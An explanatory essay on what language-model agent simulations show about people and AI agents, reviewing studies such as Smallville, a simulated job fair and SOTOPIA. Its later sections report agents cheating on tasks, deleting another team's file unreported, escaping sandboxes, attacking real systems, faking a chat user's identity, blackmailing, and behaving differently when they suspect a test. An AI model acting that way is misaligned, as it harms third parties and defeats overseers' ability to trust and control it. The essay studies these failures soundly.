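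The townspeople's orderly days come more from the harness. At the start of each day, it gives the model a description of the agent, a summary of the previous day and the beginning of a numbered plan to complete. The model writes five to eight entries, which later prompts divide into hours and then into blocks of 5 to 15 minutes. Park and colleagues explain that a model asked only what Klaus should do now would send him to lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at 1 p.m. Some of the timetable is also written into the agents' settings, such as Mei Lin's dinner at around 5 p.m. and bedtime at around 11.

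Smallville's agents have no team task, but they are repeatedly prompted for the next part of an ordinary day. Even an agent with no task would need some text to continue from, and the choice of that text would influence its behaviour.

When a conversation has no set goal, the model's general conversational habits are easier to see. Mei often greeted her husband formally and ended their conversations by saying that it was good talking to him, as always. Other agents suggested that Isabella add a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event to her party. These ideas had little to do with her character, but she rarely refused, and when someone later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests, causes this behaviour.

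ChatDev's executives were just as agreeable, but the rule for ending their conversations required agreement. Isabella was agreeable without such a rule, so the model is a more likely source of the habit than the workflow, at least for GPT-3.5, which both simulations used.

### A test for emergent behaviour

Researchers call a behaviour emergent when it arises from the interaction between agents without anyone having specified it. The designers' choices suggest three questions to ask before using the word:

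- Was the behaviour in the prompt, or did something in the prompt imply it?
- Did the controller, or another part of the harness, require it?
- Did the success criterion reward it?

A "yes" may explain only part of a behaviour, so it helps to note what is left over.

| Behaviour | In the prompt? | Required by the harness? | Rewarded? | Left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recruiter at the job fair states a hiring goal | Yes, through its job and the setting | It has to write down its first thoughts | Yes, good hiring is the aim | Very little |
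| SimClass returns from steak to AI | Yes | A manager agent picks the speakers | Yes, the survey gives no points for straying | Which agent did it, and the robot chef |
| Samantha stays quiet in CGMI | She has a shy persona | Yes, the controller rarely picks her | No | Nothing about the agent |
| Isabella holds a party | Yes | No | No | Very little |
| Twelve other agents hear of the party | Implied by planning a party | The harness asks agents who meet whether to react | No | Who told whom, and how far the news went |
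| The finance student claims coding experience | No | No | No, hiring the student makes a run fail | The claim itself |

Behaviour that the setup doesn't explain can be interesting. Zhang and colleagues had assigned classroom management to the teacher, the assistant, the class clown and the note taker, but the inquisitive classmate led the class back to the lesson after the digression about steak. The return itself was planned, so only the agent that led it was slightly surprising.

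The finance student's invented experience and the endless goodbyes in CAMEL both pass all three questions. They happened in tightly designed simulations and made the results worse. This suggests that failures in task-oriented simulations can be useful evidence about the model. Designers work hard to prevent failures, so one that persists is often better evidence than a success, which may have come from the prompt.

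AgentVerse, which takes its agents through four fixed stages, offers a similar contrast. Van Duijn and colleagues report that its agents volunteered to help one another, conformed when others criticised them, and occasionally acted destructively. The third question may explain the volunteering, since it helps a team finish its task. It doesn't explain destructive acts that led to worse outcomes, unless those acts were a shortcut to part of the goal.

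If a behaviour passes the three questions, nobody planned it, but the model may have learned it from its training text rather than developed it through interaction. Van Duijn and colleagues warn of a thin line between emergence and retrieval. In Project Sid, up to 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft became farmers, miners and guards, followed tax rules they had adopted together, and passed on religious ideas. But the internet has many descriptions of villages with farmers, guards and taxes. Even a name can prompt a model to repeat something from its training text. One Smallville agent had a neighbour called Adam Smith, and described him as an economist who had written *Wealth of Nations*.

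One remedy is to use information that the model can't have read. For example, no training text contains the invitation to Isabella's party, so an agent could learn of it only by talking to somebody. But the model could have supplied the decorations from memory, because its training text describes what people usually do at parties.

Another remedy is to give the same prompt to a single agent. If it shows the behaviour alone, the group did not produce it. The finance student might well make up the same things when answering a fixed list of interview questions as when talking to a recruiting agent, and in that case the boasting would be unplanned but not emergent.

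Experiments with the naming game come closer to passing. In this game, agents interact in pairs, without central coordination, and a shared convention can spread through the whole population. That result is not very surprising, since the game is about arriving at shared names. But the studies van Duijn and colleagues describe also found two effects that nobody could have seen by questioning one agent at a time: populations showed strong collective biases even when their members appeared unbiased individually, and small committed minorities overturned an established convention.

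### The case for fixing the task

If the prompt explains so much of the agents' behaviour, a designer might prefer to specify less and see what the agents do. But open-ended runs are hard to compare. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that, without a protocol for every interaction, a small variation in one agent can change the course of the whole simulation.

Simulating Smallville's 25 agents for two days took several days of real time and cost thousands of dollars, and Park and colleagues describe a single run of the full town. In that run, five of the twelve agents invited to a party came. Even if each had decided independently, that result would be compatible with a true attendance rate anywhere from about 15% to 72%. In fact, their decisions were not independent, since Maria had invited Klaus. Li and colleagues, by contrast, could repeat their job fair many times, then add one finance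 student and see what changed.

A fixed task also makes it easier to find the causes of agents' behaviour. The hidden persona block in the cooking experiments and the extra sentence in ChatCollab's team rules are useful because everything else stayed the same. Zhang, Feng and colleagues argue that research on agents should proceed this way, by designing interventions to test hypotheses about behaviour. In their view, studying a model's internals is not enough, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its memory, surroundings and past interactions.

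This argument supports controlled changes more strongly than fixed tasks, because a researcher can also change one thing in an open world. Park and colleagues interviewed their agents with parts of the memory system switched off. An agent called Abigail did not know her acquaintance Rajiv when she had no record of her observations. Another agent, Maria, had met Wolfgang many times but could not suggest a birthday present for him without reflections (the general conclusions that agents draw from their observations). With reflections, she proposed something related to his interest in mathematical music composition.

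Simulated social networks allow larger experiments. In a 2024 study of misinformation that van Duijn and colleagues describe, accuracy labels and blocking certain influential accounts significantly reduced the spread of false stories, but encouraging agents to comment did not. The agents had no common task, but the researchers could change the platform and measure the effect.

It takes care to keep everything else constant in such a world, as an exercise in van Duijn and colleagues' textbook shows. Two baristas, Dolores and Maeve, have matching personalities and work for the same moody cafe manager. Maeve ranks her memories by recency, relevance and importance, as in Smallville. Dolores has a fourth term for emotion:

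score = recency + relevance + importance + emotion

The emotion term measures the strength of the feeling from 0 to 1, and the program multiplies it by 1.5 if the feeling is negative. For example, if a compliment and an insult each score 0.5 on each of the first three terms and 0.8 for strength of feeling, Maeve gives both a total of 1.5. Dolores gives the compliment 2.3 and the insult 2.7, so the insult is more likely to reach her next prompt and affect what she does.

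The textbook presents this as a controlled test of a bias towards bad memories, and reports measurable shifts in behaviour. But Dolores, unlike Maeve, gives extra weight to all emotional memories, good or bad, and then more to the bad ones. The two also share a workplace, so if Dolores becomes gloomy, Maeve may hear about it and remember it. A cleaner test would give Maeve the same extra weight for emotional memories, without the further weight for bad ones, and put the two baristas in separate copies of the cafe.

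## What the simulations can and cannot show about people

The finance student at the job fair exaggerated its experience, much as a human applicant might. Li and colleagues suggest that such boasting can "shed light on human psychology and behavior" by prompting researchers to ask why people embellish their credentials. Possible reasons they give are social pressure and competition. They also compare the simulation's misplaced recruits to skills mismatch, which economists define as a gap between the skills employers want and the skills people have. They propose that firms use the simulation to test remedies for this mismatch before trying them on real applicants.

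The simulated fair is only loosely comparable to skills mismatch. In its simplest version, every job seeker suited the team, so the only problem was that recruits ended up in the wrong jobs. A country that is short of programmers has a different problem, which better interviewing would not solve.

The suggestion about boasting deserves a closer look, because many claims about people rest on the same kind of inference. It needs four premises:

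1. The simulated situation matches the real one in the ways that affect the behaviour.
2. Agents in that situation behave as people do, and differ from one another about as much.
3. The same causes produce the behaviour in agents and in people.
4. A change that works on the agents would therefore work on people.

### Who knows what

A human applicant doesn't know what the recruiter is thinking, but in some simulations a single model sees everything about both characters and writes the whole conversation. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, measured how much difference this makes.

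They used the scenarios and characters of SOTOPIA. Two characters share a setting, such as a patio where one of them is selling an antique chair for $100. Each also has a private goal, such as buying the chair for $80, and a profile that may include a secret, such as paying for a student's college education. Zhou and colleagues ran the scenarios in three ways:

- Script: one model sees both profiles and both goals, and writes the entire conversation at once.
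- Agents: two agents take turns, and each sees only its own goal and the information its character would have.
- Mind readers: two agents take turns, but each can also see the other's goal and secrets.

The researchers ran 450 conversations of each kind (scripts, mind readers and ordinary agents) with GPT-3.5 and another 450 of each with Mixtral-8x7B, using five pairs of characters per scenario. GPT-4 then scored how well the characters achieved their goals, from 0 to 10. Scripted characters and mind readers both scored significantly higher than ordinary agents.

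Two kinds of scenario help explain why. In one, strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common. Mind readers did about as well as the scripts here, so the ordinary agents' main obstacle was missing information. In the other, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price. Mind readers did significantly worse than the scripts, so knowing the other side's limit was not enough. A model writing both parts seems to steer them towards a sale:

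| Measure | Script | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Haggling that ends in a deal | 94% | 30% |
| Point at which the mutual friend's name first comes up (0 = start, 1 = end) | 0.13 | 0.39 |

In one script, a character asks a stranger almost at once whether he knows Jacob, who happens to be the friend they share.

Zhou and colleagues did not have people haggle over the same goods, so the 30% was not measured in people either. The comparison shows that the scripts and the agents differ, but not how far either is from real life.

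Human raters found the scripts more natural, probably in part because the agents were long-winded. A researcher who chose a method by how natural its transcripts sound would therefore have picked the scripts, in which the characters know things they shouldn't.

Zhou and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripted conversations and had it play separate agents again. Its conversations sounded as natural as the scripts, and its deal rate rose to 93%, but it barely improved at finding mutual friends. It had learned to name someone early, as the scripts did, but lacked the information that made their guesses correct. In one conversation, a trained agent asks about Chris and then Demetrius, neither of whom the other character knows.

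Papers often leave out whether one model writes both sides of a conversation or each agent writes its own lines. Zhou and colleagues had to read Smallville's code to learn that one model wrote both sides in the original version. That makes the spread of news about Isabella's party somewhat less impressive, since such a model can have one character bring up the invitation and the other welcome it. Zhou and colleagues propose that researchers publish a "simulation card" with such details.

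The simulated job fair resembles real hiring in that each prompt contains only one agent's biography and memory. Unlike in real hiring, the job seekers don't need an income, nobody checks references, and each career is described in only a line or two.

### Interviews from one prompt or two agents

In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews*, De Baer, Doğruöz and colleagues (2025) found the opposite preference for job interviews. They started with summaries of 100 real, anonymous job histories. For each summary, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B wrote one interview from a single prompt and another as two agents, an interviewer and a candidate. Both models then judged the interviews in pairs, picking the one that seemed less likely to be AI-written or declaring a tie. The table shows how often each kind of interview won.

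| Interview written by | Judge | Two agents | One prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 49% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 | GPT-4o | 62% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | 54% | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 | Llama 3.3 | 81% | 8% |

The two-agent interviews used about six times as many tokens.

Several things could explain why this result differs from Zhou and colleagues'. The models were newer, the conversations were interviews, and the agents were prompted to speak briefly and pass for human. The judges were also language models rather than people, and De Baer and colleagues mention an earlier study in which GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators of dialogue only about 66% of the time. Their comparison included no real interviews, so a win means only that one artificial interview looked less artificial than another.

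The candidate's prompt includes an instruction to "try to answer in an evasive way" if the job history contains nothing useful for answering a question. The conversation prompt at the job fair doesn't offer this option. De Baer and colleagues did not count how often agents invented experience, but if one sentence can make an agent evade a question instead of boasting, the boasting reflects the prompt more than the behavior of real job applicants.

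### Plausibility as the only check

Researchers often judge whether agents behave as people do by reading transcripts, though the question should be tested against data on human behaviour. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies that used interacting language-model agents to reproduce human social behaviour. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as assessments of believability by the researchers themselves, hired raters or another language model. Another seven used such checks as their main evidence.

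The review includes *MetaAgents* among the studies that depend on their authors' judgement. This is a little harsh, since Li and colleagues compared the recruiters' lists with a fixed answer key, but they wrote the key themselves and no human recruiters took the same test. They acknowledge the problem as one of ecological validity, which is how well a finding from an artificial setting holds in the natural one, and recommend comparing the simulation with historical data or parallel real-world experiments.

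Larooij and Törnberg's standard is operational validity, which means that a model is accurate enough for its intended purpose, even if it is not perfectly realistic. They look for a check that addresses the mechanism or outcome the model is supposed to inform, evidence from real people, and results that hold over repeated runs. By this standard, a realistic tone of voice is weak support for a claim about hiring. The comparison of classroom talk with human teachers' Flanders ratios uses real data, but it tests the form of a lesson, not what pupils learn. The study that compared simulated pupils' replies with real ones was better matched to its purpose. In that study, the prompted models rarely made the same mistakes as the children.

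Larooij and Törnberg also report that most of the studies ran their simulation only once, which they attribute partly to cost. In their example, 100 agents each have 10 interactions in each of 100 steps. At OpenAI's prices in June 2025, one run cost about $5 with the cheapest model and $100 with a stronger one. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two settings, with ten repeats, takes 1,000 runs, which would cost about $5,000 with the cheapest model and $100,000 with the stronger one. They give the second total as half a million dollars, which seems to be a mistake. The job fair simulation did better than most, with 50 runs per version.

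By 2026 the lack of shared standards had become a common complaint. *Position: Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML that year, calls for common benchmarks and open data, and warns against using untested simulators in high-stakes decisions. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that small design choices, such as how agents store memories, can lead to large differences as agents interact, so researchers should claim only what their tests support.

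Researchers have also begun to build those tests. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reconstructs published experiments on people from start to finish, runs agents through them, and concludes that current agents differ from people in specific ways. *Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks* (November 2026) notes that most such work examines one simulated user talking to one assistant, and extends it to collaboration in groups.

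### The average person, many times over

A simulation can get the average right and still go wrong if its agents are too similar. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, attribute this similarity to training, which rewards a model for predicting common expressions and so pulls it towards an "average persona". In their example, players try to guess two-thirds of the group's average guess. GPT-4 favoured the same numbers as people (33, 50 and 66) but chose other numbers much less often than people did.

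Of the 21 influential studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed, 14 compared agents with some evidence about people. All 14 compared averages, and nine also compared variation. Seven of those nine found that the agents varied less than people.

How much applicants differ in honesty matters a great deal in hiring. Two groups of applicants could each average one false claim per interview, with everyone in the first group making one and a tenth of the second group making ten each. Catching a few liars would prevent far more false claims in the second group than in the first. The job fair simulation can't show which group is more realistic, because its 50 runs are samples from one model playing the same few characters, not 50 groups of people.

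A suitable test would compare how much simulated and real people's answers vary, as well as their averages. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes such a test with 3,200 participants from 16 identity groups. Researchers measured whether a model playing members of a group gave less varied answers than the members themselves.

When a simulation's agents vary too little but their average matches human data, Wu and colleagues would still accept qualitative claims about the group, such as that a certain pattern appears. They would be wary of exact proportions and of stories about individual agents. If the average is also wrong, they doubt that we can learn much about people from the simulation.

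The choice of model adds to the uncertainty. Wu and colleagues cite one study in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 kept cooperating with partners who defected up to 30% of the time, and another in which models never cooperated again after a partner defected. A researcher who read only one of these studies could draw the wrong conclusion about language models, and even more easily about people.

### The same result for different reasons

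The clearest evidence that similar outcomes can have different causes comes from a game played on a network. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeats a large human experiment with agents in place of people. The game is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player makes one choice that applies to all of their neighbours. Two cooperators earn 7 points each, a defector earns 10 from a cooperator, and every other outcome earns nothing. One network is a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other has 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours each. In a control condition, the neighbours change every round.

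The researchers tried nine models on the grid and kept Llama 4, which came closest to the human level of cooperation. As with the human players, cooperation among its agents fell after the early rounds and then levelled off. The table shows the average share of rounds in which a player cooperated, with the standard deviation between players in brackets.

| Network | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
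| Grid | 0.37 (0.17) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| Irregular network | 0.41 (0.16) | 0.31 (0.15) |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 0.29 (0.21) | 0.24 (0.05) |
| Irregular network, changing neighbours | 0.32 (0.21) | 0.36 (0.09) |

Some of the agreement in averages comes from the researchers choosing the best of nine models. The agents varied less than people in all four conditions, though only slightly on the irregular network with fixed neighbours.

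Their decision rules differed more. People who had just cooperated became more likely to do so again as more of their neighbours cooperated. On the grid, the agents' probability of cooperating in the same circumstances differed from people's by an average of 39 percentage points. After defecting, these agents responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite way to people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random reduced the 39-point error to 25 points, but did not reproduce the human rule.

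The agents get wrong how players respond to one another, which the cooperation curve alone doesn't show. Their predictions of what happens when neighbours become more generous depend on those responses and could easily be wrong, even if the curve makes the agents look like good stand-ins for people. Similarly, a simulated job fair could reproduce the real rate of bad hires and still be useless for testing ways to reduce it.

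### Repeating the textbook

A simulation may agree with social science because its model's training text includes a great deal of social science. Researchers dispute whether this explains the results of the naming game, in which populations of agents settle on shared names. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the models reproduced conventions from their training text, and that they recognised the structure of the game despite the original researchers' precautions. "Observationally equivalent" means that both explanations, emergence and leakage, predict the same transcripts, so the transcripts alone can't show which is correct.

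The original researchers accept in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) that training text can spoil some experiments, but they deny that it rules out studying dynamics that really do emerge between agents. That seems right in general, though whoever claims emergence still has to show it. Recognising a coordination game from training text could explain why agents agree on a name. It doesn't so easily explain how a small committed group overturns that agreement, but experiments with people had already documented such tipping points, and the training text may have included reports of them.

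Disguising a task only partly prevents models from recognising it. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues called the two moves in the prisoner's dilemma "green" and "brown" so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game. Wu and colleagues warn that models can sometimes infer a scenario even after researchers remove the identifying details.

People often write about applicants who exaggerate in job interviews, so an agent that boasts may be repeating what they have written. Its behavior might match that of real applicants, but it would not be independent evidence about them, because it comes from the same writing that a researcher would want to check it against.

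### What would test the explanation of boasting

The best way to find out why agents boast is to change one possible cause at a time. Besides competition, the main candidate is that the model fills gaps in a short biography. The two explanations make different predictions:

| Change to the fair | If the model is filling gaps | If competition drives boasting |
|---|---|---|
| The biography also lists what the seeker can't do | Much less boasting | Little change |
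| The prompt mentions many rivals for the job | Little change | More boasting |
| The recruiter stops asking about specific skills | Less boasting | Little change |

Even if the agents boasted more when they had rivals, that would show only how agents behave. To find out whether people do the same, researchers would need to vary the number of rivals facing human applicants whose records they could verify, and compare how often people made false claims, which people made them, and how they responded to the change. If people and agents responded alike to several such changes, including some that rarely appear in writing about interviews, a shared cause would be much more credible.

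Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*, doubt that language-model agents are suited to explanation at all, even if they become more realistic. Their thought experiment starts with the Bass model, a standard account of how a new product spreads. If *F* is the share of people who already have the product, the share who adopt it next is

f = (p + qF)(1 − F)

where *p* is the influence of advertising and *q* the influence of other people. With *p* at 0.01 and *q* at 0.15, 1% of people adopt at the start, and 4.25% when half the population already has the product. A researcher can raise *q* and see exactly what word of mouth does.

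Zeng and colleagues then imagine replacing the formula with 100 agents, including an enthusiast called Novy and a traditionalist called Stony. A step in the Bass model often stands for a year, but a conversation lasts minutes. The modeller has to limit the agents' small talk, tell them when to decide, and give them memories. Stony must stay in character while changing his mind believably over the years. The simulation produces a lot of dialogue and an adoption curve, but it has no *q* to adjust. Zeng and colleagues call this an "uncanny valley", because the agents are too detailed to reveal a mechanism but still too artificial to pass for people.

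Task-oriented simulations avoid some of these problems. An interview takes minutes both in life and in the simulation, and nobody's character has to develop over decades. A designer can also change one sentence in a prompt and keep the rest, which gives some control, though it is cruder than *q*.

### Uses that need less realism

These weaknesses matter more for some purposes than for others. Zeng and colleagues rate language-model agents as weak for explanation, mixed for prediction, and strong for what they call social learning, which includes training and role play. They list classroom simulations among the suitable uses. Li and colleagues suggest that recruiters could use the simulated job fair to practise spotting mismatches between candidates and jobs, and that planners could use it for early ideas when bringing people together would be impractical.

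Agents can be useful for practice even if they don't faithfully imitate people. A recruiter can learn to ask applicants for concrete examples of past work by interviewing an agent whose motives are nothing like a person's. Whether the skill carries over to real interviews matters more than the agents' realism, and is easier to test. Researchers could randomly assign trainee recruiters to practise with agents or to spend the same time on an ordinary course, then compare how well the two groups judge real applicants.

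Rehearsal can still teach the wrong lesson. If simulated pupils improve after any correction, trainee teachers may learn that vague feedback works. Larooij and Törnberg point out that models told to play members of a social group often produce exaggerated stereotypes, which would be especially poor preparation for recruiters.

A simulation used for prototyping only has to expose problems worth checking. In the simulated job fair, recruiter agents did much worse when each job seeker could attend up to three interviews. An organiser might therefore test that schedule with a few human recruiters first, without assuming that they would struggle for the same reason.

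Larooij and Törnberg think such simulations may be most useful early in research, as a source of ideas for theories. For example, Li and colleagues noticed that job-seeking agents often expressed confidence in unfamiliar areas when a recruiter asked about them. Perhaps human applicants also exaggerate more when asked "Do you have experience with interface design?" than when asked to describe their last job. An employer could test this by randomly assigning the two questions to real applicants and checking their answers against their work records.

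## What the simulations can and cannot show about AI agents at work

A simulated recruiter is much closer to an AI agent that screens applicants for a real firm than to a human recruiter, because the two agents are both built on language models and may even run on the same one. Firms have also begun to build teams of agents that look like the simulated ones. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human resources agent that processes new hires and must coordinate with IT agents that arrange access and finance agents that set up payroll.

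A finding about simulated agents may not apply to working ones, because a working agent may run on a different model, have different tools, face higher stakes or act on different assumptions about its situation.

### The model

An agent's conduct depends heavily on which model it runs on. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One of the tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

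Anthropic has compared successive Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an agent away from everything outside its task. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports how often each model used files or login details from outside the sandbox.

| Test | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan: runs with cheating | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
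| | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| Anthropic: scenarios in which the model went outside the sandbox | Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

A model's developer is a poor predictor of how often the model cheats. Of the three Google Gemini models tested, the one that cheated most did so almost eight times as often as the one that cheated least. Updating a model can change the cheating rate as much as switching suppliers, so a firm that had tested its agents on Mythos 5 would need to test them again after moving to Mythos 5.2.

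Some of the variation may come from measurement. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to look for cheating in its own tests. Because this monitor can miss cases, the institute treats its results as lower bounds. If the monitor missed mostly subtle cheating, models that cheat subtly would look more honest than they are. But missed cases seem unlikely to explain a range from under 1% to over 60%.

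Some findings, including those from the job fair, the CGMI lessons, Smallville and the CAMEL conversations, rest on GPT-3.5 alone, so their percentages describe only one old model. Such studies can show that a failure is possible in a given setup, which is useful to a designer, but they provide little evidence of how often to expect it.

Comparisons within a study are more likely to hold up with other models. Recruiters at the job fair did worse when each seeker could attend several interviews, and a stronger model might do better in both versions but still do worse in that one. But the effect of a change in setup can also depend on the model. In Shafin and colleagues' experiment, the waterfall workflow clearly lowered two models' performance and made almost no difference to a third's. Running the job fair again with half a dozen models from several developers would show which of its results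 are specific to GPT-3.5.

### Tools and stakes

At the job fair, an agent can only talk and make lists. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software company in which the agent also has to do office work. The agent can browse the web, write and run code, and use the company's systems for storing code, sharing files, planning projects and chatting. The 175 tasks come from software development, project management, finance, human resources and administration. Other language-model agents play the colleagues, each with a name, a job and some information that the agent may need.

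Programs or a language model check each task at several points, such as whether the agent contacted the right person and whether the final file is correct. Unfinished work earns partial credit:

score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × *C*

where *C* is 1 if the task is complete and 0 if it isn't. An agent that earns four points out of five therefore scores 0.4, and only a finished task can score more than half.

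In the original tests, the best agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and completed 24% of the tasks. In a later version of the paper, the best agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and completed about 30%. Both models have had several successors, so these scores don't describe current agents.

The failures are more informative for anyone who studies role-play. In one task, the agent asked a simulated colleague whom it should introduce itself to next. The colleague named someone on another team, but the agent treated the task as done without contacting that person. A researcher would have to check what the agent did next to find the fault, because the conversation alone, with its sensible question and clear answer, might seem to have gone well.

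In another task, the agent couldn't find the person it needed in the chat system, so it gave a different user that person's name. The finance student at the job fair similarly invented experience it lacked. A recruiter can ignore a doubtful story, but everyone else who used the chat system would now see the wrong name. Simulations in which agents only talk can't show this kind of damage, or whether an agent that tells a small lie would also alter a record.

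Nothing real is at stake in TheAgentCompany, because its customers and accounts are fictional. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the view that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more serious ones. This is plausible, since an agent that deletes another team's file without telling anyone has a habit that would be dangerous elsewhere. But an agent might take more care with a payroll than with temporary files, or it might take more shortcuts because the task is harder. Tests without real consequences can't show which would happen.

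User reports at least show that similar things happen in ordinary work. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, which a language model sorted by type and severity. About 43% involve an agent that did more than its user wanted, 17% involve destructive actions and 6% involve cheating on a measure of success. The model rated 121 (3.4%) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm.

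Nobody has verified these reports. They also can't give a failure rate, because there is no count of the tasks that went well. People are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a slightly padded summary, and they can't report cheating they never noticed, so the mix of incidents in real work could be quite different from the mix in the reports.

### What an agent believes about its situation

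In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. It later found a fourth case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published that September, analyses the cases. In each one, the model was given an exercise against a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open.

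In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details that leaked from one of them to enter a security company's live database. In its written reasoning, the model generally described its surroundings as a simulation.

Anthropic at first largely accepted this reasoning and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The September assessment withdrew that interpretation, on the grounds that a model's statements about its beliefs are not enough to establish what it believes. Two of the experiments behind this change are similar to ones researchers could run on role-playing agents.

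In one test, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence that the original had received from its surroundings, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its steps. It could read the evidence correctly, but the long record of its own earlier work seems to have biased its reading.

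In the other, Anthropic restarted the run just before the model committed to the malicious package and changed the evidence about whether the system was real. Stronger signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which the model noted that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out in 22% of runs.

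The model's behaviour hardly changed even though its stated belief changed a great deal. Role-play studies often explain an agent's choices by quoting its reasoning, as Klieger and colleagues did when the developer agent wrote that it was waiting for a document. That explanation may well be right, but it would have been more convincing if they had removed the supposed reason and found that the agent stopped waiting.

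The other models behaved differently in a similar exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The internal research model wrongly concluded it was on a copy of the internet, then stopped as soon as it realised its mistake. Its stopping may have been luck, because it carried on in most reruns.

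A mistaken statement about the internet can't explain every such case. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a separate UK AISI test in which the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions against real systems. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model used fake identities to submit malicious code, and that Anthropic called the model's behaviour severe.

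These incidents undermine the assumption that agents who know they are in a simulation will behave at least as well in reality. An agent may act more recklessly in a simulation than it would at work because it sees no harm in playing along. Or it may carry the same attitude into real work when something there reminds it of an exercise. There is also evidence that an agent may behave better in a simulation than it would at work. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments of 2025, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail more often when it stated that the scenario was real than when it stated that it was a test.

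Building a better simulation doesn't fully solve the problem. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a test, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the test can't show what they would do if they mistook a real system for a simulation. For this reason, Anthropic is cautious about generalising from the test.

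### When agents suspect a test

An agent can also work out that it is in a test without being told. OpenAI reports that its newer models can often tell (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 says it suspects a test more often than other recent Claude models do, and that Anthropic thinks this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. A low rate of misconduct in a test could therefore mean that an agent behaves well in general, or only when it thinks someone is checking. The same doubt applies to the differences between models in Gray Swan's results.

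Role-play simulations are probably easy for language models to recognise. Applicants at the simulated job fair, for example, come with a "Tasks" line, which real applicants don't have. AIAIAI.FYI advises developers to give test environments realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal the test. Realism is easier to achieve in a coding task, which can use an actual software library, than in a simulated classroom.

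Asking the agent whether it suspects a test is only a partial check, because Anthropic found that the answers depend on how the question is worded. When Anthropic described a follow-up question to Mythos 5 as a private note, the model admitted possible real-world harm in 27% of cases, compared with 13% otherwise. A researcher could instead run the same hiring task in several versions, from a bare prompt to one with realistic applications and emails. If the agents hire equally well in all of them, suspicion probably isn't driving the results. If their behaviour changes as the setting becomes more convincing, the bare version doesn't reliably show how an agent would behave at work.

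### Which findings are likelier to carry over

An agent that suspects it is being tested still lacks any fact that nobody passed on to it. ChatDev's workflow reduced a discussion of Python and Pygame to the single word "Python", so any model in the programmer's position would have lost the detail about Pygame. A better model might ask about it or guess correctly, which may reduce the harm, but the workflow would still leave it out. Khatua and colleagues' study of paired programming agents is evidence that such gaps still mattered for much stronger models with working tools and real codebases.

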